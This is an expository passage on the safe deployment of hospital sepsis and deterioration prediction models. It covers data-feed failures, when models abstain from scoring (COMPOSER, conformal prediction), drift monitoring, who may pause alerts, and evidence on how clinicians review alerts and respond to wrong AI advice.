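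If the data feed fails, an expiry time limits the harm from old readings, but it would send nurses to remeasure patients whose new readings were already in the record. The software should therefore also check that readings are still arriving. In a hospital with 400 patients, each with a set of vital signs taken every six hours on average, about 17 sets should arrive every 15 minutes. If they arrived at random, fewer than one in 10 million 15-minute periods would have none by chance, so the software could report a failure after one such gap.

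A connection failure on one ward is harder to spot. A ward of 24 patients sends only about four sets of observations an hour, so an hour with none would occur by chance about 2% of the time. In practice, such gaps would be more common because nurses take observations in rounds. Regular test messages from each ward's system would show whether the connection worked without waiting for a patient's reading.

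When a data feed returns after a three-hour outage, all the delayed readings may arrive together. The software should order them by time of measurement and calculate one current score for each patient. If it treated them as new, it could send nurses alerts about readings they had acted on hours earlier.

A hospital can test these safeguards during silent running. It could disconnect the laboratory feed from the model for an hour and check whether the software reports the failure.

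## When the model should decline to give a score

An out-of-date reading is one reason to withhold a score. Even with a full set of recent readings, a model can be a poor guide if its developers never meant it for that type of patient or if its training data included almost no similar patients. In these cases the software should abstain and tell staff explicitly that it is giving no score for the patient now.

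### Ineligible, unfamiliar and uncertain patients

Ineligible patients are those the developer did not intend the model for, such as children in a hospital that uses eCART. Fixed rules about age, ward and treatment are enough to identify them. New readings won't make these patients eligible, so the software should mark them as unmonitored instead of prompting for more data.

Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, patients are eligible, but their data differ so much from the training data that the model's tested accuracy may not apply to them. The cause may be a rare disease, a typing error or many missing tests. Someone should check the data first, because correcting an error may be enough to produce a valid score. If the data are right, a clinician has to assess the patient without a score.

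A patient's outcome is uncertain when the patient resembles many people in the training data, some of whom deteriorated and some of whom did not. More information can help, such as a repeat blood test or the doctor's notes from that morning. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of medical language models, distinguishes asking for more information from handing the decision to a clinician. It argues that a test that only lets the model answer or abstain can hide this difference.

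### How COMPOSER tests for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that returns "indeterminate" for some patients, has a built-in test to detect unfamiliar cases. Shashikumar and colleagues trained it on emergency and intensive care records from the University of California San Diego and also tested it at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. It makes a new prediction every hour.

The software uses 34 vital signs and blood results and six background details, such as age and length of stay. It takes the median when there are several readings in an hour and carries the last value forward when there are none. It fills any remaining gaps with the average from the training data. It also calculates each measurement's recent trend and the time since staff last took it.

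**Weighting by age.** The software rescales each value so that zero is the training average, then multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with time:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*² × *h* / 24)))

Here *h* is the number of hours since the measurement, and *a* is a number that training sets separately for each input. A new reading has a weight of 1. If *a* is 1, its starting value in training, the weight falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after 24. Since zero stands for average, an abnormal result moves towards normal as it ages. The developers wanted the model to allow for old data without learning that frequently tested patients are sicker, because testing habits differ between hospitals.

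A neural network condenses the inputs into 40 numbers. The software compares the pattern of these numbers, ignoring their overall size, with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. If 5% or fewer of the cases in a set are at least as unusual as the new patient, the patient does not fit that set.

The model labels a patient "indeterminate" if they fit neither the set of septic patients nor the set of stable patients. If they fit at least one, a final network gives a sepsis risk between 0 and 1. Using both sets makes the model less likely to withhold a score from septic patients, who may look unlike stable patients but resemble other septic ones.

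### What the test guarantees

COMPOSER's comparison is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that judge a new case by its rank among past ones. The basic formula is:

*p* = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual as this one) / (*n* + 1)

The number of reference cases is *n*, and the added ones count the new patient as a member of the group. Suppose there are 999 reference cases and 4 of them are at least as unusual as the new patient. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and software with a cut-off of 0.05 abstains. (COMPOSER's published formula leaves out the added ones, which hardly matters with a large reference set.)

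If the new patient and the reference cases come from the same population, at most 5% of new patients will have a *p* of 0.05 or less. This guarantee limits how often the software declines to score ordinary patients. It does not ensure that the test will detect unusual patients, or that the scores of accepted patients are right. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes, which is when a hospital most needs the test.

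COMPOSER rejected more than 5% of cases, even at the hospitals that supplied its training data. In intensive care it returned "indeterminate" for 25% to 28% of non-septic hours and 12% to 14% of septic ones. In emergency departments it did so for 14% to 16% of non-septic hours and 7% to 10% of septic ones. This is probably because the developers selected the reference cases by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, rather than at random, so a fairly ordinary patient with many missing tests can look unusual. That is a reasonable choice for safety, but it means the 5% cut-off can no longer be used to predict how many patients will go without a score.

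### The effect on false alarms

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at Emory and with the original Epic Sepsis Model in San Diego. The table shows their results converted to false alarms per day in a 20-bed unit.

| Unit | Comparison model | False alarms, comparison model | False alarms, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, intensive care | Plain neural network | 142 | 21 |
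| Emory, emergency | Plain neural network | 83 | 18 |
| San Diego, intensive care | Epic Sepsis Model | 63 | 14 |
| San Diego, emergency | Epic Sepsis Model | 24 | 23 |

Abstention probably does not explain the whole improvement at Emory. In intensive care there, the share of non-septic hours with a false alarm fell from 33% to 9%. COMPOSER rejected at most 28% of non-septic hours, so abstention could explain the full 24-point drop only if nearly all of the rejected hours would otherwise have had false alarms. The two networks also treated old data differently, which may explain some of the improvement.

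The plain network's published results are also inconsistent. The paper reports a specificity of 67% and a positive predictive value of 23% in Emory's intensive care units. Patients there were septic in only 3% of hours, so at that specificity no more than about 9% of alerts could have been correct. The paper may have calculated the two figures in different ways, so the exact size of the reduction is doubtful.

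In San Diego's emergency departments, COMPOSER had almost no advantage over the Epic model in false alarms, and a smaller share of its alerts were correct (21% against 36%). But it warned a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the Epic model.

### Sepsis deaths after COMPOSER went live

Two San Diego emergency departments began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, which allowed for season, patient numbers and severity of illness, predicted 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The observed death rate was 17% lower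 than predicted in relative terms, or 22 fewer deaths.

The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the 1.9-point effect depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Every department had alerts over the same months, so there was no comparison group to check that prediction. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other.

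The two departments also recorded about 11% more septic patients per day after the launch. As in other sepsis studies, alerts that prompted more cultures and antibiotics could have added milder cases to the count. But average severity at the onset of sepsis did not change, which counts against this explanation.

The alerts could plausibly have reduced deaths, because nurses answered more than half of them by saying that they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But Boussina and colleagues do not report how many patients went unscored or what happened to them, and they did not compare COMPOSER with a version that could not abstain. The study therefore supports the alert programme as a whole, but it did not test whether labelling patients "indeterminate" helped.

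### Trading coverage for accuracy

*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether intensive care patients with sepsis will survive their hospital stay. It uses conformal prediction to identify patients for whom the prediction is uncertain, whereas COMPOSER's test looks for unfamiliar patients.

The model calculates one *p* for survival and another for death, and rules out any outcome whose *p* is at or below the cut-off. Suppose *p* is 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. With a cut-off of 0.15, only survival remains, so the model predicts it. With a cut-off of 0.05, both outcomes remain possible, and the software flags the patient for a clinician to review.

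A lower cut-off makes the remaining predictions more reliable but leaves more patients without a prediction. The table shows this trade-off at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data and in a database of other American hospitals. The error rates cover only patients for whom the model made a prediction.

| Cut-off | No prediction, Boston | Errors, Boston | No prediction, other hospitals | Errors, other hospitals |
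|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17% | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| 0.10 | 29% | 15% | 39% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 10% | 63% | 14% |
| 0.001 | 75% | 4% | 87% | 7% |

At the 0.10 cut-off, the paper reports an error rate of 10.5% in Boston, against 34.6% when the same model had to classify everyone. The 10.5% is the number of errors divided by all patients, including the 1,229 for whom the model made no prediction. Among the patients it did classify, 14.8% of predictions were wrong. The 34.6% is high because the researchers set the model that classified everyone to miss as few deaths as the one that could abstain, which led it to predict death for almost every uncertain patient. Both versions made the same errors on the remaining patients, so abstaining passed the difficult patients to clinicians without improving the model's predictions.

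The method can also rule out both outcomes, which is meant to flag a patient unlike the training data. This never happened in either group, although 93 of the 103 inputs differed significantly between the two databases. The test uses the model's predicted probability, so an unusual patient can pass if the model makes a confident prediction. A hospital that wants to detect such patients needs a separate check of the inputs.

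### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Software can sometimes find the missing information itself. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, extended COMPOSER with a language model that reads clinical notes. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert as before. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as confusion, a positive blood culture or chest pain. A separate calculation then ranks 19 possible conditions by how well they fit those signs. For these scores, the software issues an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

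In a silent run on 754 emergency visits, sensitivity stayed at 71%, while positive predictive value rose from 25% to 58%. The true rise is probably smaller, because some unnecessary alerts may not have been counted. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first.

The language model's role seems to matter. When the researchers had it decide directly from the notes whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34% in their test on stored records.

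This system helps only with patients whose risk is uncertain. It does not send "indeterminate" cases to the language model, although notes might explain why a patient's data look strange. It also has to wait until someone starts writing a note, which could delay an alert for a patient who is getting worse quickly.

### Which patients go without a score

The most serious objection to abstention is that the sickest patients may also be the most unusual, so the model could give no score when they need it most. COMPOSER's results are reassuring for sepsis. It rejected septic hours about half as often as other hours, and in the typical test group only 1.1% of septic patients had every hour of the warning period rejected. But COMPOSER has a separate reference set for septic patients. A ward model would have to cover deterioration from bleeding, heart failure, blood clots and many rarer causes,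 and a patient with a rare cause might match nothing in its reference set.

For uncertain patients, the results from Yang and colleagues show how dangerous it would be to treat a missing prediction as good news. These are the death rates at the 0.10 cut-off:

| Model output | Died, Boston | Died, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| No prediction | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Death | 52.4% | 46.1% |

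In Boston, patients without a prediction were five times as likely to die as those predicted to survive. Among survivors, those without a prediction also stayed in intensive care longer, with a median of 89 hours compared with 55.

Abstention may also be concentrated in small groups. Suppose a test rejects 500 of 10,000 patients, exactly the promised 5%. If 200 patients belong to a minority group, the test could reject 100 of them and 400 of the other 9,800. Half of the minority group would go unscored, compared with about 4% of everyone else, and the overall guarantee would still hold. Shashikumar and colleagues report rejections by type of unit and by sepsis, but not by race or age, so their results don't show whether this happened.

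One remedy is to give each group its own reference set, which limits wrongful rejections within that group. The set must contain at least 19 cases, because with fewer, the smallest possible *p* is above 0.05 and the test can never reject anyone. However, a separate set does not make the score more accurate, so if the model learned little about a group, accepting more of its patients may only replace missing scores with inaccurate ones.

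### How staff read a missing score

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested developers' common assumption that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as if the software did not exist. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

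On the difficult decisions studied, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction. Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of the wrong predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians withheld needed treatment more often than those working without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

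After three cases without AI, and before any with it, the clinicians had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so they had not misunderstood the rules. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. But the conditions were more favorable to abstention than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction.

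A blank space or a bare "indeterminate" is therefore a poor message. The screen could instead give the reason and the next step, for example "No score: blood pressure may be a typing error. Recheck it and continue normal observations." None of these studies tested such wording. On a ward that uses NEWS2, staff can fall back on that score, which still sets the observation schedule.

### Reporting accuracy and coverage together

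A developer can make almost any model look accurate by having it give no score in difficult cases. For example, a hypothetical model that scores every patient flags 500 of 1,000 deteriorating patients, a sensitivity of 50%. A new version gives no score to 200 of them and flags 480 of the other 800. Its developer could advertise a sensitivity of 60%, even though it flags 20 fewer deteriorating patients.

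Anyone who publishes the accuracy of a model that abstains should therefore also give:

- the share of patients and of hours with a score, overall and in each patient group
- sensitivity with unscored deteriorations counted as misses
- the rate of deterioration and death among unscored patients
- the reasons for the missing scores

The same rule should apply when researchers leave patients out of a model's test. Tuttle and colleagues excluded the few stays with missing or irregular scores from their study of the Epic Sepsis Model, and acknowledge that these exclusions "may be informative".

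### When the whole hospital changes

Checking patients one at a time can miss a change that affects all of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original Epic Sepsis Model's alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system, the number of patients in hospital had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

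Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains part of the higher share but not the higher total number of alerts, because cancelling operations adds no alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have concerned patients who were very ill. But nurses still had to deal with them, and many hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

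In the weekly figures, the share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. The share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% before the pandemic, then rose to 10.6% in the second week. The number of alerts stayed within its earlier range until the third week because the hospitals were emptying. COMPOSER's developers suggest using the weekly or monthly share of "indeterminate" results as a trigger for updating a model.

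Slow changes are harder to notice because nurses don't see a sudden surge in alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis than it would have in its original period, and raise seven more false alarms among the 89 without sepsis.

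To guard against slow change, the San Diego team uses a dashboard to check whether the median of every input stays within limits taken from the training data. Every two weeks, the team also recalculates sensitivity and positive predictive value. This recalculation needs outcomes, which arrive late, and treatment can distort them.

### Monitoring without outcomes

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that needs no outcome data. It relies on the fact that several versions of a model, with slightly different settings, usually fit the training data about equally well. These versions mostly agree on familiar patients but tend to disagree more on patients for whom the model is likely to fail.

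D3M uses a neural network whose last layer stores a range of plausible settings. Before launch, the developer takes a sample of familiar patients, draws many versions of the model from that range, and compares each with the main model:

disagreement rate = patients classified differently / patients in the sample

The developer records the highest rate among the versions, then repeats the process with many other samples to learn what is normal. After launch, the software finds the highest rate for each new batch of patients and issues a warning if it is above, say, 95% of the earlier values.

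Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days among general medicine patients. They trained the model on data from before 2018. Its accuracy barely fell in later years, and D3M rarely gave a false warning. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of older patients. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the change.

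D3M gave unreliable results on small batches of patients. On a heart disease dataset, it detected a known loss of accuracy in 69% of tests with 50 patients, but the rate varied widely between repeated runs. At a 5% false-warning rate, a hospital that ran the test weekly would expect two or three false warnings a year.

D3M needs a neural network, so a hospital could not apply it directly to a ward model built from decision trees, such as eCARTv5. It also uses only inputs and predictions, so it would not detect a change in a hospital's rules for intensive care admission. Hospitals therefore still need to check outcomes when they become available.

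### Who may switch a model off

The University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems that use such alerts must be able to assess and disable them quickly, and suggest a role for the hospital groups that oversee clinical AI. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that data stewards or an oversight committee review D3M's warnings, then decide whether to retrain the model, audit it or run it silently.

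A committee that meets once a month is too slow for an emergency like Michigan's. A sensible arrangement would let any nurse or doctor report a problem and let a named senior clinician on each shift pause alerts immediately, though none of these studies tested it. Pausing carries little risk if the hospital has kept its normal observations and bedside score. The committee would decide when to restart the alerts. Meanwhile, the software could keep calculating scores without showing them to staff on the wards, so that the committee had current results to examine.

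Everyone who normally receives the alerts must hear immediately when the software is paused. A rapid response team that does not know it is off may take the lack of alerts as a sign that no patients are deteriorating.

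## Why clinicians must review alerts, and whether review works

Hospitals have a nurse or doctor decide what each alert means for the patient because the software is often wrong and cannot examine anyone. Clinicians filter out many false alerts, but they also accept some false ones and dismiss some correct ones. How much review protects patients therefore depends on how the hospital organises it.

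### What an alert leaves out

At its lower threshold, eCART gave about ten false alerts for each correct one in its live test. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable figure in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*. Acute-care doctors read the records of 3,995 patients whose eCART score had at some point been in the top 5%, and judged that 2,480 (62%) had deteriorated, then or later. The figures differ mainly because the live test's is per score and the doctors' is per patient. The doctors may also have counted patients who recovered on the ward as having deteriorated.

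The other 38% were false alarms. Some had ordinary causes, such as a pulse that jumped when the patient got out of bed. A nurse in the room would see the cause immediately, but the model receives only the pulse.

A patient who triggers a false alert can still be seriously ill. Shashikumar and colleagues found that about half of COMPOSER's false sepsis alarms involved patients who met at least one of six other conditions within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator. A reviewer who asked only whether the patient had sepsis could miss these problems.

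Staff also know things that never reach the record in a usable form. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system behind Bayesian Health's device. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". A nurse can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe, and may know that an inhaled drug has just raised his pulse or that he has said he does not want intensive care.

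Clinicians also cannot tell from a score alone why a patient is deteriorating or which treatment to give. Pulick and colleagues studied 622 deteriorating patients at Loyola University Medical Center, of whom 48% needed drugs against infection, 37% a rapid infusion of fluid, and 15% a diuretic, which removes fluid. Two patients with the same score may therefore need opposite treatments. The researchers trained models to predict the right treatment, but the average AUROC ranged from 0.87 for drugs that control heart rhythm to 0.66 for drugs that prevent clotting, so a doctor would still have to check the suggestion.

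Finally, someone must be accountable for the decision. The doctors Henry and colleagues interviewed saw diagnosis and treatment as their own responsibility, and said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with the system. A doctor can also explain a choice to the patient and change it if it isn't working.

### Reviewing alerts and watching everyone else

Hospitals can review an alert before or after they send a team. Kaiser's remote nurses, who screen alerts first, work from much the same record as the model, so an incorrect blood pressure reading could make both wrong. The New Jersey team assesses patients at the bedside, where it can see more, but it makes an unnecessary visit for every false alert.

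Both arrangements leave out patients who never trigger an alert. However carefully staff review alerts, they cannot find more patients this way than the model flags:

share of deteriorations found through alerts = sensitivity × share of correct alerts that reviewers accept

Staff can find deteriorating patients whom the alerts miss only through continued observation. This includes checking routine vital signs, acting on a nurse's worry about a patient whose measurements look normal, and responding to a relative's request for an urgent review.

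Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, and ordinary observation would catch 60 of them in time. A model flags 50, staff respond to every alert, and observation still catches 60% of the other 50. The hospital now finds 80 patients. But if staff come to rely on the software, and observation catches only 20% of the unflagged patients, the total falls back to 60 and the hospital has gained nothing. (The gain would probably be smaller than 20 in practice, because a patient whom the model misses may be hard for a nurse to spot too.)

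*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that over-trust can cause: commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Reviewing alerts can prevent commission errors but not omission errors, because in those cases there is no alert to review.

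### How clinicians judged TREWS alerts

TREWS provides unusually detailed evidence on review because clinicians record in the software whether they think a flagged patient has sepsis. Henry and colleagues report two years of results from five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591, including 82% of all visits that involved sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged visits.

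The next table compares those judgements with a later classification of the same visits from their records. The figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |
| Nobody recorded a judgement | about 400 | about 2,900 |
| No alert | 1,772 | about 436,000 |

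Review was a useful filter. Clinicians dismissed three-quarters of the false alerts they judged. About 25% of all flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 51% of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed.

But clinicians also dismissed 29% of the alerts they reviewed in patients with sepsis. Of the 9,805 visits that involved sepsis, 5,388 (55%) had an alert that a clinician agreed with, and the other 45% depended on ordinary care.

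Some of these apparent mistakes were probably sound decisions. Doctors responding to a TREWS alert judge whether the patient has sepsis now, so a doctor who answers no at noon may be right even if the patient becomes septic by evening. A doctor who dismisses the alert may still watch the patient closely. Some of the 5,256 patients without sepsis whose alerts clinicians confirmed may have had infections that needed treatment anyway. Others may have received unnecessary antibiotics because a clinician trusted a false alert, but the counts don't show how many.

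The pattern of dismissals is more worrying. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. A second opinion from software should be most useful for patients without the usual symptoms. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night, even after the researchers adjusted for how patients presented. Emergency staff and clinicians who had recently used the system dismissed fewer correct alerts.

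### Lower mortality after prompt confirmation

In 2022 the Johns Hopkins researchers reported on deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. These patients were among 590,736 the researchers followed at the five hospitals while the system was live. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower death rate in relative terms, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were.

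Every hospital in the study had TREWS, so the study does not compare patients with and without alerts. The researchers also did not assign anyone to prompt or slow confirmation. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger claim than its design supports. Freethink notes that the researchers describe the result only as an association, and that patients who waited longer may have had a small or overwhelmed care team. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible.

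A hypothetical example shows how much that could matter. Suppose 500 septic patients are on calm units, where 10% die, and 500 are on busy units, where 14% die, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the calm units and 40% on the busy ones. The death rate is then 11.3% among patients with prompt confirmation and 13.0% among the others. Prompt confirmation appears to give a 13% relative reduction in deaths, but only because patients with prompt confirmation are more likely to be on calm units.

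The patients may also have differed. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for patients with complicated acute illness, who were probably more likely to die, and adjusting for recorded data may not account for all of that extra risk. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians confirmed the most advanced cases fastest.

Press accounts have also misreported what the study measured. The researchers grouped patients by whether a clinician confirmed the alert, but CIDRAP describes patients whose clinicians "acted" on the alerts, and Medical Device Network describes doctors who responded in a timely manner. A doctor who examined the patient within ten minutes and decided against sepsis would have responded promptly without confirming the alert.

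Antibiotic orders came 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician promptly confirmed sepsis than when nobody judged the alert or someone dismissed it. This difference is partly to be expected, because doctors order antibiotics when they believe a patient has sepsis. When the researchers counted any prompt judgement, whether or not the clinician agreed with the alert, the difference was 1.12 hours. This is a fairer estimate of what prompt review might achieve, though some of the difference could arise because staff on busy units are slower both to review alerts and to order antibiotics.

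### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell from live ward records what a clinician would have decided without the software. They can find this out in experiments, because there they control the advice and know the right answer.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

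Half of the participants also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference between participants who saw explanations and those who did not could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Participants mostly did not use this evidence that the model was faulty.

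A rough calculation suggests that, when predictions came without explanations, these clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about 20% of cases had received biased predictions and the rest standard ones. The gains and losses would cancel out when the share of biased predictions, *w*, satisfies 2.9 × (1 − *w*) = 11.3 × *w*.

Other experiments point in the same direction, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

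| Task | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 80% to 82% correct, by experience | 20% to 46% correct |
| Diagnosing autism | 62.5% correct | 40.0% correct |
| Interpreting X-rays | 13.4 points above unaided accuracy | 4.8 points below it |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment with 27 radiologists that produced the mammogram results. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers did best, but even they got fewer than half of the images right. The autism figures are from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*.

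In the X-ray experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's feedback. That may be why wrong feedback did less damage, although students still lost 9.6 points. A ward nurse can similarly examine the patient and note a first impression before opening the model's reasons for the alert.

Clinicians may follow advice they do not much trust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes what appears to be the same experiment and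 stresses that wrong advice made the dermatologists less accurate than they were without AI. Both can be true, because a group that seldom follows the AI can still lose accuracy when it does.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how clinicians behave on wards. Participants worked from images or written cases, with no patient to examine or harm. The advice they received was also correct far more often than ward alerts are. A nurse who finds that nine in ten alerts are false is unlikely to trust them too much.

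Nearly all of eCART's scores below the threshold turn out to be right, so nurses would be correctly reassured many times before a low score was wrong, much as the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. On a ward, automation bias is probably more dangerous when there is no alert than when there is one, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When staff stop responding

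Too many false alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or not at all. Henry and colleagues write that, in hospitals without dedicated staff, users of most systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023, and calls the habit of ignoring unreliable advice a "silent override".

Mirugwe attributes the 13% figure to the Epic Sepsis Model but cites the Yale comparison, which tested the Epic Deterioration Index and not the sepsis model, so the figure may belong to the index. Acknowledgements are also a poor measure of care, because a nurse may go straight to the patient without acknowledging the alert, or acknowledge it without checking on the patient.

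TREWS did much better, with clinicians evaluating 53% of flagged patients within an hour and 73% within three hours. One reason may be the modest number of alerts, about nine flagged patients a day per hospital if all five hospitals used the system throughout the two years. Even so, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

At clinicians' request, the developers also made alerts easier to check by delaying each one until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. This probably helped clinicians trust the system, but it reduced the early warning that is the main reason to use a prediction model. A hospital that wants earlier alerts has to accept that reviewers will sometimes find nothing wrong yet.

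The TREWS users interviewed mostly liked it. They called it a "second pair of eyes", and a nurse said it helped staff get patients seen by a doctor sooner. Several worried about over-reliance, and one had seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing". The interviews covered one hospital where the system had gone well, and one of the researchers works for Bayesian Health.

### Whether required review only shifts the blame

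A sceptic could say that required review mainly protects the hospital and the supplier. They could say a nurse should have known better if she accepts a wrong alert, or point to the recorded alert if she dismisses a correct one. The decision is recorded under her name, even though she did not choose the model, the threshold or the number of patients in her care.

Much of the evidence supports this complaint. Clinicians followed biased predictions even when an image showed the fault, and they wrongly dismissed more alerts at night. Junior staff are the least able to question the AI. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is confidently wrong, and a consultant surgeon said that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it".

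The complaint is valid when review is only a compulsory click, but it is too strong as a case against review in general. The TREWS clinicians dismissed about 15,400 false alerts that could otherwise have led to unnecessary treatment. If clinicians didn't review alerts, a hospital would have to let the software order treatment before anyone knew whether the patient needed fluid or a diuretic, or send a team to every alert, and the team would then have to review it.

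Who gets blamed for a missed alert depends on how the hospital treats errors. If reviewers miss correct alerts mostly at night, when one nurse has to cover too many patients, the managers who set the staffing and the alert threshold share the responsibility. A hospital that requires review but provides no time for it is shifting blame onto the reviewers, as sceptics claim.

### What a working review needs

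Each alert needs a named reviewer on every shift, because when an alert goes to a whole team, each member can assume that someone else has answered it. An unanswered alert should also pass automatically to a second person after a set time, because even with TREWS, 27% of flagged patients had no recorded judgement after three hours.

The reviewer should see the readings behind the score and how old they are, so that there is something to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Showing readings may help even though explanations failed in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, because a nurse can repeat a blood pressure in a minute, whereas a marked X-ray is hard to check. No one seems to have tested whether listing readings with their times reduces errors on wards.

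Reviewers must be free to disagree with both high and low scores. A nurse should be able to dismiss an alert without a senior colleague's permission, and to call the team for a patient with a low score. Some clinicians told Henry and colleagues they feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a doctor disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment.

When a clinician dismisses an alert, recording a short reason, such as "pulse raised after walking, normal on recheck", lets the hospital learn from the decision. Choosing from five or six common reasons, with room for a note, would take a few seconds. If clinicians on one ward give the same faulty monitor as the reason for half of their dismissals, the hospital can repair it.

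The hospital should then audit both overrides and misses. A second clinician could read a random sample of dismissed alerts, without knowing at first what happened to the patients, since hindsight makes any dismissal before a death look careless. Misses won't appear in any list of alerts, so the hospital has to find them by checking deaths and transfers for cases with no alert. The clinicians who review alerts should hear the results. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, one suggestion was personal experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

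### Staffing arithmetic for one ward

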